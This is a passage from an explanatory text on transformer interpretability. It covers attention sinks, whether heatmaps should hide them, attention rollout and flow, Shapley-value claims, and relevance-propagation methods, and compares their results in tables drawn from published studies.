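Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, added the second half of the layer, where a residual connection carries the vector past the feed-forward network and a second normalization follows. They applied each version of the calculation to all of BERT's layers and combined the results with attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' matrices together. They ranked the words by how much each contributed to the final [CLS] vector, and compared this ranking with one from gradients multiplied by the words' vectors. The table gives the average rank correlation for three tasks.

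| Included in the calculation | Film reviews | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights and a measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Weights and vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| The same, plus the residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus the first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus the second normalization | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

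Vector lengths and the residual connection account for nearly all of the improvement. Surprisingly, the fifth row does no better than the weights alone, even though it uses the exact calculation from 2021, so an exact calculation for one part of a layer can still describe the whole model poorly. A plausible reason is that the second normalization reverses much of the rescaling done by the first, so including only one of them distorts the result.

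Modarressi and colleagues still left out the direct effect of the feed-forward network because its nonlinear activation function can't be split exactly into one term per token. A later method, DecompX, approximates that split and tracks each token's contribution through to the classifier's output.

The high correlations show that the full calculation ranks words much as gradients do, but they don't prove that either ranking is faithful. The calculation is useful partly because it is fast. For 256 short film reviews, all the versions together took about five seconds, while gradient-based maps between positions in every layer took about two hours.

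## Why do heatmaps light up on the first token and on special tokens?

A dark vertical stripe is one of the most common patterns in an attention heatmap. It means that many rows have most of their weight on the same token, usually a separator, a start marker or the first word. The short vectors at [SEP] suggest that such a stripe may contribute little, but they don't explain why it forms.

Clark and colleagues measured the stripes in BERT on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, most 128 tokens long. [SEP] occurs twice in such a passage, so it would get about 1/64 of the attention if the heads spread their weight evenly. In layers 6 to 10, it got more than half. Early heads put much of their weight on [CLS] instead, and heads in the last layers put much of theirs on full stops and commas. Kovaleva and colleagues had expected some stripes to fall on linguistically meaningful words, such as nouns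 or negations, but hardly any did.

Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to [SEP] is a no-op, a way for a head to add almost nothing when its function doesn't apply. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, for instance, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues doubted that [SEP] collects a summary of the passage for other positions to read, because it would then have to attend broadly to the passage, but more than 90% of its attention went to itself and the other [SEP].

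To test this idea, they computed how much BERT's prediction error would respond to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where the weight on [SEP] becomes large, the response to changing that weight was very small. A short value vector would have this effect, because the value vector is the derivative of the head's output with respect to the weight:

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = v_j .$$

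But this test covers only small changes, and removing such a token altogether can have a very different effect.

### What happens when the first tokens disappear

A language model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with the text, and one way to save memory is to keep only the latest tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, using Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, the model's perplexity was 5,158. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step, so its predictions were useless. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 in the cache, perplexity was 5.40.

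The opening words of a book are unlikely to be that informative about its later chapters. When Xiao and colleagues replaced them with four line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions but not those particular words. They named such positions attention sinks. The next table shows perplexity on a longer collection of books when different numbers of the first tokens were kept in the cache.

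| Model | None | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

The damage varied greatly across the four models, and a single token repaired it in three of them. Llama 2 needed more than one, and Xiao and colleagues suspect this is because its training texts did not all begin with the same token.

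Their explanation is that a head with no good match for its query still has to put its weight somewhere, because every row sums to 1. If a sink has a weight of 0.8 and the cache drops it, the softmax multiplies the remaining weights by five, and the head adds five times as much of every other value vector. A sink can therefore be indispensable even though it contributes little itself and small changes to its weight hardly matter, because it keeps the other weights small.

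The first position suits this role because, in a left-to-right model, every later position can attend to it. It can't attend to them, so its vector contains no information about the rest of the text. A dark first column in a GPT-2 or Llama heatmap therefore can't mean that the heads are retrieving a summary of the passage.

### How a token becomes a sink

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, traced the sinks to a few extremely large activations, where an activation is one component of the vector at one position. In a middle layer of Llama-2-7B, a typical activation had a size of about 0.2, but up to four reached hundreds or thousands. These large activations always appeared in the same two components, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also appeared at words such as "and" and "of". A dark column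 at the first full stop may therefore result from these activations rather than from how the model uses punctuation.

Setting these four numbers to zero in the layer where they first appeared cut Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average over many texts left accuracy at 68.94%. So the model needs these numbers, but their values hardly depend on the text.

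The massive activations attract attention because each layer normalizes its input before computing queries, keys and values. Normalization shrinks everything except the few huge components, so the key at that position is nearly the same whatever word is there. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that in Llama-3-8B this key is short but points in nearly the same direction as most queries, which makes the dot products large. The value vector at the first token is also much shorter than average.

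Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of the weight on average. By this measure, 99% of Llama-3-8B's heads had a sink on ordinary text, and 91% had one on random tokens. None had one when the input was a single token repeated. The vectors at all positions are then identical, so every position has the massive activations and the attention spreads out. GPT-2 XL still had sinks in 62% of its heads on such input, probably because it adds a different position vector to each token.

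They also trained small models of about 60 million parameters to see when sinks appear. In a run of 20,000 steps, sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then grew stronger. Models trained on much less data did not develop them. The sink's location depended on the training texts. When the first two tokens of every training text were random, the sink moved to the second token.

Gu and colleagues provide the best evidence that a sink need not carry information. They trained a model in which each head had an extra key with a value vector fixed at zero. In that model, 73% of the heads used the extra key as their sink and none used the first token, yet the model predicted text as well as one without the extra key. When they replaced the zero vector with a long one, the sink moved back to the first token. Training therefore favoured a position whose value vector did little harm.

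### Do sinks limit the mixing of information?

Sinks may be useful as well as harmless. Each attention layer mixes information between positions, so after many layers their vectors can become too similar to distinguish. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks slow this mixing by keeping many heads nearly inactive.

In one head of the model Gemma 7B, a token attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. The value vector is longest at the apostrophe and shortest at the start token, so the head makes a large update in the first case and almost none in the second. In another test, the effect of changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", spread much further to other positions without the start token.

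That comparison is weaker than it seems, because removing a token that was always present in training may disturb the model in other ways. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a fixed start token. Removing that token eliminated the sinks but also raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.

Their theory also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In Llama 3.1, 46% of heads put an average weight above 0.8 on the start token in the 8-billion-parameter version, 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version. Small models had almost no sinks when trained on texts of 128 tokens, but many when trained on longer texts. Gu and colleagues found a clear increase with size in only one of five model families, but they used a lower threshold of 0.3, and the share of heads above it can't rise much when nearly all of them already pass.

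### The mechanism in GPT-2

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out how the smallest GPT-2 produces its sink. Each head in GPT-2 adds a fixed vector $b$, the query bias, to every query. Leaving out terms that don't affect the comparison, the score is

$$(q_i + b) \cdot k_j = q_i \cdot k_j + b \cdot k_j .$$

The last term is the same for every query position $i$. If it is much larger for the first key than for the others, it strongly raises the first token's attention weight in every row, whatever the words are.

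In GPT-2, heavy attention to the first token starts with the vector that marks a token as first in the text. The feed-forward network in the first layer turns this vector into a signal with three massive components. In later layers, the key matrices convert that signal into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias.

The researchers disrupted each part of this process on 300 texts, including reviews, mathematics problems and code. They measured the average attention weight on the first position in layers 4 to 11, which was 0.563 without any disruption. They used only the second half of each text because early tokens have few other tokens to attend to.

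| Change to the model | Weight on the first position, as % of normal |
|---|---|
| Set the query biases to zero | 44.7 |
| Give the first position the second one's position vector | 3.0 |
| Remove all position vectors | 17.5 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 50.3 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 6.2 |
| Swap the unprocessed position signals | 99.0 |
| Disable the key matrices' response to the three massive components | 65.2 |
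| Disable their response to three random components | 100.0 |
| Erase the first word's own vector | 99.7 |

Erasing the first word made no difference, so a dark first column in GPT-2 reflects the position, not the word. The comparison between processed and unprocessed signals also shows convincingly that the later layers respond to the feed-forward network's output. But no single change to the biases or key matrices removed the sink completely, so other parts must contribute.

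The mechanism isn't universal either. Other models have sinks without query biases, without feed-forward networks or without any position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues infer that training produces a sink from whatever parts are available. That fits the argument of *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) that some tasks can't be done without one. Because the mechanism varies, a repair designed for GPT-2 may fail in other models.

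### No-op or broadcast?

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives very high attention but carries little information. A heatmap can show only the attention. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves information out of its definition, and shows that the same stripe can come from two different computations. One is the no-op. In the other, which the paper calls broadcast, the sink has an ordinary value vector, which the head adds to many positions at once.

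The length of the sink's value vector separates the two. Suppose that every row has at least $1 - \epsilon$ of its weight on the sink, that the head's output is never longer than $\delta$, and that no value vector is longer than $V$. Then the sink's value vector $v_s$ must satisfy

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon} .$$

If a head puts 0.95 of its attention weight on the sink, its output is no longer than 0.1, and no value vector is longer than 2, then the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 0.21. So a head that puts most of its weight on the sink can produce an output near zero only if the sink's value vector is short.

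The second diagnostic is the stable rank of the head's updates, roughly the number of independent directions they take across positions. In a broadcast, every position receives a multiple of the same vector, so the stable rank is close to 1.

Fesser and colleagues applied both measures to vision transformers, which process image patches as tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model, the sinks formed two groups. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, as expected for no-ops. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and updates with a stable rank of about 1.

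Interventions supported this division. Replacing a no-op sink's value vector with zeros changed the final patch vectors very little, while replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector changed them much more. Replacing a broadcast sink's value vector with zeros had a large effect, but a sink's value vector from a different image worked nearly as well as the original, so most of what these heads broadcast was the same for every image.

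Sun and colleagues had found something similar in Llama-2-7B, where the sinks' contribution was nearly identical at every position and for different texts. Such a sink adds a constant that the model may need, but it doesn't help explain how the model handles a particular input. In BERT and vision transformers, a sink could also broadcast information about the input, because every position can attend to every other. Fesser and colleagues trained a small model to do this, but when they tested pretrained models, they mostly found sinks that add a constant.

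### Models designed to do without sinks

If sinks exist because the weights must sum to 1, relaxing that rule should remove them. In a 2023 blog post, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the softmax's denominator, which has the same effect as adding a token whose key and value are zero. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models use a learned version, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{c} + \sum_l e^{s_{il}}} ,$$

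where each head has its own learned number $c$. According to Su and colleagues, MiMo-V2-Flash also uses a learned term of this kind. The head discards the share that goes to $e^c$ and does not rescale the rest, as *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, so the weights in a heatmap row can sum to much less than 1. If "dragged" had scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 0 for the three words of "The film dragged", and $c$ were 2.5, the weights would be 0.09, 0.15 and 0.06. The other 0.69 would go to no token at all.

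Heatmaps can still have stripes after this change. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that sinks in GPT-OSS come and go from layer to layer. It suggests that, because the learned term has no value vector, the model still uses massive activations at the first token to add a constant. Xiao and colleagues' small model with Miller's softmax also still relied on its first tokens, whereas one trained with a learned sink token at the start of every text needed only that token.

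Other designs drop the requirement that the weights sum to one. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight independently of the others. In a model with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, while prediction error rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. *Softpick* (2025) uses a rectified softmax for the same purpose.

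Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept the softmax and added a gate after it. The model computes numbers between 0 and 1 from the vector at the current position, and the gate multiplies the head's output by them, so it can shut off the head directly. The researchers trained several versions of a 15-billion-parameter model and released models with the gate.

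| Gate | Average gate value | Weight on the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate for each head and component | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| The same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
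| Never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

This is strong evidence for the no-op explanation, because the sink almost vanished when each head could close its own gate but stayed when the gate could not fall below 0.5. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) confirmed that gates remove sinks only if they respond to the current vector. The gate on the value vectors removed most of the massive activations but left a strong sink, so sinks can exist without massive activations.

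*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that the evidence for gating covers texts of up to 128,000 tokens and a kind of attention that many newer models don't use. In Fesser and colleagues' vision transformer, gating cut the number of no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. A separate pathway for information shared by all positions reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53.

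A heatmap from a gated model looks cleaner but can be harder to interpret. In an ordinary model, a weight of 0.95 on the first token shows that the head is probably doing little. In a gated model, the head also does little when its gate is nearly closed, but the heatmap doesn't show this. The same is true of the gate in Xu and colleagues' captioning network. Heatmap software for gated models should display the gate's value next to each row.

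### Should a viewer hide the sink?

Hiding the sink makes the links between words easier to see, which is why Clark and colleagues left [SEP] out of one of their pictures. But the weight on the sink also indicates whether a head is active. In Gemma's apostrophe head, the rows with most of their weight on the start token are those where the head does almost nothing. If that column is hidden and the remaining weights are rescaled, a reader can't tell these rows from the ones where the head makes a large update.

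Rescaling the remaining weights removes even that clue. *Opening the Black Box* (2023) followed exBERT's suggestion to hide BERT's special tokens and rescale the other weights to bring out subtle patterns. The softmax does the same rescaling when a cache drops the sink, so the heatmap shows weights that the head never used. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) warns against drawing conclusions only from attention between words if attention to special tokens matters when the model runs.

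The safest default is to hide the sink's column, leave the other weights unchanged, and print the hidden share beside each row. Rescaling makes a row with 5% of its weight on words look as strong as one with 90%, so rescaled weights are poor for comparing rows or heads. A viewer also shouldn't rescale GPT-OSS rows that sum to less than 1, because the missing weight is the only visible sign of the learned sink.

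If the software allows it, multiplying each weight by the length of its transformed value vector is better than hiding the sinks. A no-op sink then fades, while a broadcast sink stays visible. The reader can compare the sink's vector across several inputs to see whether it is constant.

Deleting the start token from the input, unlike hiding its column in the heatmap, changes what the model computes. If the model always had this token in training, it may no longer work properly when it produces the new heatmap. Even with the token in place, dark cells in the top-left corner of a left-to-right heatmap are not evidence of a sink, because the first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, and the second can attend to only two positions.

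## Can attention be traced back through many layers?

Each layer mixes information across positions, so above the first layer a weight on the position "film" is no longer a weight on that word alone. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small six-layer transformer and found that its attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer. They suggest that by then the vectors at different positions may all carry similar information. They proposed two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, that start from a position in an upper layer and work back through the layers below to estimate how much of each input word reaches that position. Both methods need only the attention weights.

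### Rollout and flow

Both methods first account for the residual connection. Let $W$ be a layer's attention matrix, averaged over its heads, and $X$ the vectors at all positions. If the value and output matrices are ignored, the attention part of the layer turns $X$ into $X + WX = (W + I)X$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Halving this so that each row sums to 1 again gives

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I .$$

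Each position is thus assumed to keep half of its earlier content and to take the other half from attention.

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices together, from the top layer $L$ down to the first:

$$\text{rollout} = A_L\, A_{L-1} \cdots A_1 .$$

This amounts to following every path from a position in the top layer to an input word, multiplying the entries along each path, and adding up the products.

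Attention flow treats the same entries as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and a word's score is the maximum flow from the top position to that word. Because several paths may share a pipe, computing this score in a deep model requires a maximum-flow algorithm.

Suppose that a model with two layers reads "film dragged", and that the matrices, with the residual connection already added, are

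$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.05 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Four paths lead down from the top position "film", two to each word.

| Word reached | Position passed in between | Entry in $A_2$ | Entry in $A_1$ | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | film | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.450 | 0.60 |
| film | dragged | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
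| dragged | film | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.300 | 0.40 |
| dragged | dragged | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.25 |

Rollout adds the products and gives "film" 0.525 and "dragged" 0.475. The maximum flows are 0.85 and 0.65. The rollout scores are shares of one mixture, so they sum to 1. The flows sum to 1.5 because the algorithm runs separately for each word, and each run can use the full capacity of the same pipes. The flow of 0.65 is therefore an upper limit on how much could arrive from "dragged", and rollout estimates the actual amount at 0.475.

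The gap between a path's product and its minimum widens with depth. A path with twelve entries of 0.5 has a product of about 0.0002 but a minimum of 0.5. Every position is connected to its own word by a path whose entries are all at least 0.5, so its flow to that word never falls below 0.5, whatever the attention weights are. Flow tends to give similar scores to a set of words, whereas rollout gives high scores to fewer words.

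Flow is also much slower. According to Abnar and Zuidema, the computation for rollout grows with the square of the text's length, while the computation for flow grows with the fourth power. A text ten times as long takes 100 times as much computation with rollout and 10,000 times as much with flow.

### Do the traced scores match the effect of removing words?

Abnar and Zuidema used a small model that read a sentence up to its verb and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, it has to use "key" and ignore "cabinets". It was right 96% of the time. To measure each word's importance, they replaced the words one at a time with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They compared these changes with the scores of the [CLS] position in each layer. The table gives the average rank correlation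 over 2,000 sentences.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, whose [CLS] vector goes to the classifier, tracing raised the correlation from 0.29 to about 0.7. The correlation with gradients rose less, from 0.46 to 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

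The raw weights in the first layer did about as well as either method, with a correlation of 0.69. This fits the diagnosis, since the positions there still hold single words, but it also means a first-layer heatmap would have been enough for this task. Rollout differs from raw attention in that layer only by the residual term, which raises the score of [CLS] itself. This difference alone cut the correlation to 0.32.

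The result did not carry over to a larger model. On 100 film review sentences, the final-layer correlations with gradients in a fine-tuned DistilBERT were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 across sentences. These differences are too small to justify preferring any of the three methods.

One example is more persuasive than the averages because an intervention supports it. The small model chose the wrong verb form for a sentence in which an early plural noun was not the verb's subject. Rollout and flow both gave that noun a high score, and making it singular reversed the prediction.

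### How much depends on the assumptions?

The equal split between attention and the residual connection is a convenience, and the ranking can depend on it. In the "film dragged" example, the attention matrices without the residual connection would be

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The table shows the rollout scores of the top position "film" for three ways of dividing the mixture.

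| Share given to the residual connection | film | dragged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Half | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Four fifths | 0.77 | 0.23 |

Kobayashi and colleagues measured an average closer to four fifths in BERT, but individual values varied too widely for any fixed split to suit every case.

Rollout and flow also ignore the value vectors, so they count a sink with a tiny value vector as contributing as much as its attention weight suggests. This probably causes more error than multiplying the matrices does. Modarressi and colleagues still multiplied the matrices, but their scores agreed far better with gradients once they built the matrices from vector lengths and the actual residual connection.

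Averaging attention flow over heads can hide an important head. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "John is a good killer", which it scored as negative with a probability of 0.89. Adding a smiling emoji made "positive" the most likely label, at 0.59. Yet the flow averaged over heads was still highest for "killer" and low for the emoji, even though some individual heads had a flow of 1.0 to the emoji.

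In models that generate text from left to right, both methods are biased towards early tokens. Suppose a text has three tokens and every position spreads its attention evenly over the positions it can attend to. After 12 layers, rollout would give the first token 94% of the third position's score. The first position can attend only to itself, so any share traced back to it stays there through all earlier layers. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

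Metzger and colleagues added such a correction to attention flow by scaling the results so that equal weights give every token the same score. They still found that, regardless of the text, the first token contributed most in both GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations. They wondered whether Reddit's short comments had taught DialoGPT to attend too much to the first token. Attention sinks are a more likely cause, since GPT-2 shows the same bias.

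Neither method includes the feed-forward networks, so they trace the attention weights through the model, which is less than tracing the information.

### Are attention flows Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, tried to give flow a firmer basis in game theory. A Shapley value divides a payoff among players who produced it together. Each player gets the average of what they add when they join, taken over all $n!$ orders in which the $n$ players could join:

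$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\, v(\text{those before } i, \text{ plus } i) - v(\text{those before } i) \,\big] ,$$

where $v$ is the payoff that a group achieves. For a given payoff, this is the only division that satisfies certain conditions of fairness. For instance, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and two players who always add the same amount get the same share. Uniqueness is attractive after the experiments of 2019, because it leaves no room for an alternative set of scores that explains the same output.

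Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that raw attention weights can't be Shapley values for any payoff if one player receives more attention than another, and that rollout scores can't be either, for similar reasons. Leave-one-out scores generally aren't Shapley values either. If two words play the same role and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero, but their Shapley values would be equal and positive.

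They claimed that attention flow does qualify if the players all come from the same layer (for example, the input words) and the payoff is the total flow. In their proof, they compute the flow once for the whole network and assume that blocking one word leaves the flow through the others unchanged.

Metzger and colleagues objected that words in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. In the two-word example, at most 1 unit in total can leave the top position "film". If "film" joins first, it adds 0.85 and "dragged" then adds only 0.15. If "dragged" joins first, it adds 0.65 and "film" then adds 0.35. Each word's Shapley value is its average over the two orders, which is 0.60 for "film" and 0.40 for "dragged". Their maximum flows are higher, at 0.85 and 0.65.

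Computing the flow once for both words doesn't help either. Any split from 0.85 and 0.15 to 0.35 and 0.65 is a maximum flow, so the scores and even their order depend on which solution the algorithm returns. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, showed that such ties are common in practice and concluded that the 2021 scores are not well defined.

Both teams found ways to make the claim hold. Metzger and colleagues run a separate maximum flow for each word and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. The flows are then Shapley values, but the researchers call this trivial, since a word adds the same amount whichever words are already in the group. In the example, the payoff would be 1.5, which is more than can leave the top position at once.

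Azarkhalili and Libbrecht instead make the solution unique. They add a penalty to the optimization,

$$-\mu \sum_{e} \big[ \log f_e + \log (u_e - f_e) \big] ,$$

where $f_e$ is the flow through pipe $e$, $u_e$ its capacity and $\mu$ a small positive number. The penalty becomes very large when a pipe is nearly empty or nearly full, so only one flow is optimal. They again define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows.

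Even if the proof is sound, we would learn little from it about the prediction, because the payoff is an amount of attention flow. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept that this amount doesn't reflect whether the prediction is correct, but think it reflects the model's confidence. That seems doubtful when the flow starts from a single position such as [CLS]. Each row of the attention matrices sums to 1, so the total flow from that position is always 1, however confident the model is.

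### Adding the predicted class

Rollout and flow produce the same scores whichever answer someone wants explained. If a review contains both praise and complaints, they can't show which words support "positive" and which support "negative". Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, therefore replaced the attention weights in rollout with scores that depend on the chosen class. For each layer $b$, they compute

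$$\bar A_b = I + \mathrm{mean}_h \big[ (\nabla A_b \odot R_b)^+ \big] ,$$

and then multiply the layers' matrices together as before. Here $\nabla A_b$ is the gradient of the class's score with respect to each attention weight, $R_b$ is the relevance of each weight, $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell, the plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero, and the mean is taken over heads. The row for [CLS] gives the final scores.

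The relevance comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer. Each unit passes its share to the units below in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same in every layer.

Chefer and colleagues' method can separate the evidence for two classes, but it discards negative numbers, so words that count against the chosen class don't appear. Seeing those words requires computing a second map for the other class.

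Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, dropped rollout altogether and propagated relevance through every operation in the transformer, including the feed-forward networks. Attention is awkward for LRP because it multiplies two computed quantities, the weights and the values. Earlier versions treated the weights as constants and passed all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP gives half to each. For weight $A_{ji}$, value components $V_{ip}$ and output components $O_{jp}$ with relevance $R_{jp}$, the weight receives

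$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\, O_{jp}}\, R_{jp} ,$$

apart from a tiny term that prevents division by zero. Suppose that one component of a head's output is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2, and that its relevance is also 2. The two tokens have equal weights, but the first one's term gets a relevance of 3 and the second one's gets −1. Half of each amount goes to the token's value and half to its attention weight.

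The relevance of the weights then passes back through the softmax to the queries and keys:

$$R(s_i) = s_i \Big( R(\alpha_i) - \alpha_i \sum_j R(\alpha_j) \Big) ,$$

where $s_i$ is a score and $\alpha_i$ the weight computed from it. A word can therefore receive relevance for attracting attention as well as for what it passed on.

The softmax rule doesn't preserve total relevance exactly. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so the inputs shouldn't receive all the relevance. *Revisiting LRP* also objects that LRP methods for transformers leave out how the model encodes word order, which breaks conservation and loses the relevance of position. Newer work such as *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) still uses AttnLRP's rules.

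### Which methods pick out the right words?

Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods by replacing tokens with a neutral value, once from the highest score to the lowest and once in the reverse order. If the ranking is good, the model's confidence should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. They measured the area between the two confidence curves. For questions about a text, they also checked how often the token with the highest score was inside the correct answer. "Rollout with gradients" is a later version of Chefer and colleagues' method that uses attention weights and gradients without LRP. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps from a blank input to the real one.

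| Method | Film reviews, Llama 2 | Next word, Llama 2 | Top token in the answer, Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% |
| Rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 5% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| Rollout with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% |

Plain rollout did worse than random scores on Llama 2, so the tokens it ranked lowest mattered more than those it ranked highest. The bias towards early tokens could explain this, since each token in Llama 2 can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the model has strong attention sinks. Adding gradients made rollout one of the better methods.

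Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found a similar pattern for flow. Their best version calculates capacities by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, setting negative results to zero, and averaging over heads. They masked between 10% and 90% of the top-ranked tokens and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability, given here in percentage points.

| Method | Short film reviews | Full film reviews | Yelp | Amazon | News topics |
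|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 34.8 | 32.9 | 38.3 | 35.3 | 30.1 |
| Rollout | 32.2 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 24.9 |
| Flow | 37.1 | 31.3 | 39.8 | 38.8 | 35.2 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 39.9 | 35.5 | 41.1 | 37.5 | 37.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.1 | 35.0 | 40.9 | 43.4 | 39.3 |
| Flow with weights × gradients | 42.7 | 49.8 | 42.9 | 43.9 | 39.8 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, which contradicts the ordering Abnar and Zuidema found on verb agreement. Flow beat raw attention on four, though usually by only a few points. Flow with gradients had the best score on four datasets, but it led integrated gradients by half a point on Amazon reviews and news, and two other methods beat it on Yelp. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suspect that slang and typing errors in the reviews explain the Yelp result. They did not include AttnLRP in the comparison.

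Masking tests have a weakness, because text full of gaps is unlike anything the model saw in training. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, avoided this problem by returning to verb agreement, where grammar determines which word should matter. They used about 29,000 samples of real text and explained the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural verb forms. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens, counting only correct predictions. ALTI-Logit combines an analysis of vector lengths and directions with each layer's direct effect on the output score.

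| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |
| Gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7% | 69.0% |

AttnLRP was clearly the best method on Llama, but ALTI-Logit beat it by 16 points on GPT-2. The methods ranked the same way on the larger version of each model. Two of the researchers had also worked on AttnLRP, so bias is unlikely to explain why it did worse on GPT-2. The researchers could not explain why the best method differs between models with such similar components. In the Llama heatmaps they inspected, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to the subject but also to the token that marks the start of the text.

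## What happens to the information after a head has read it?

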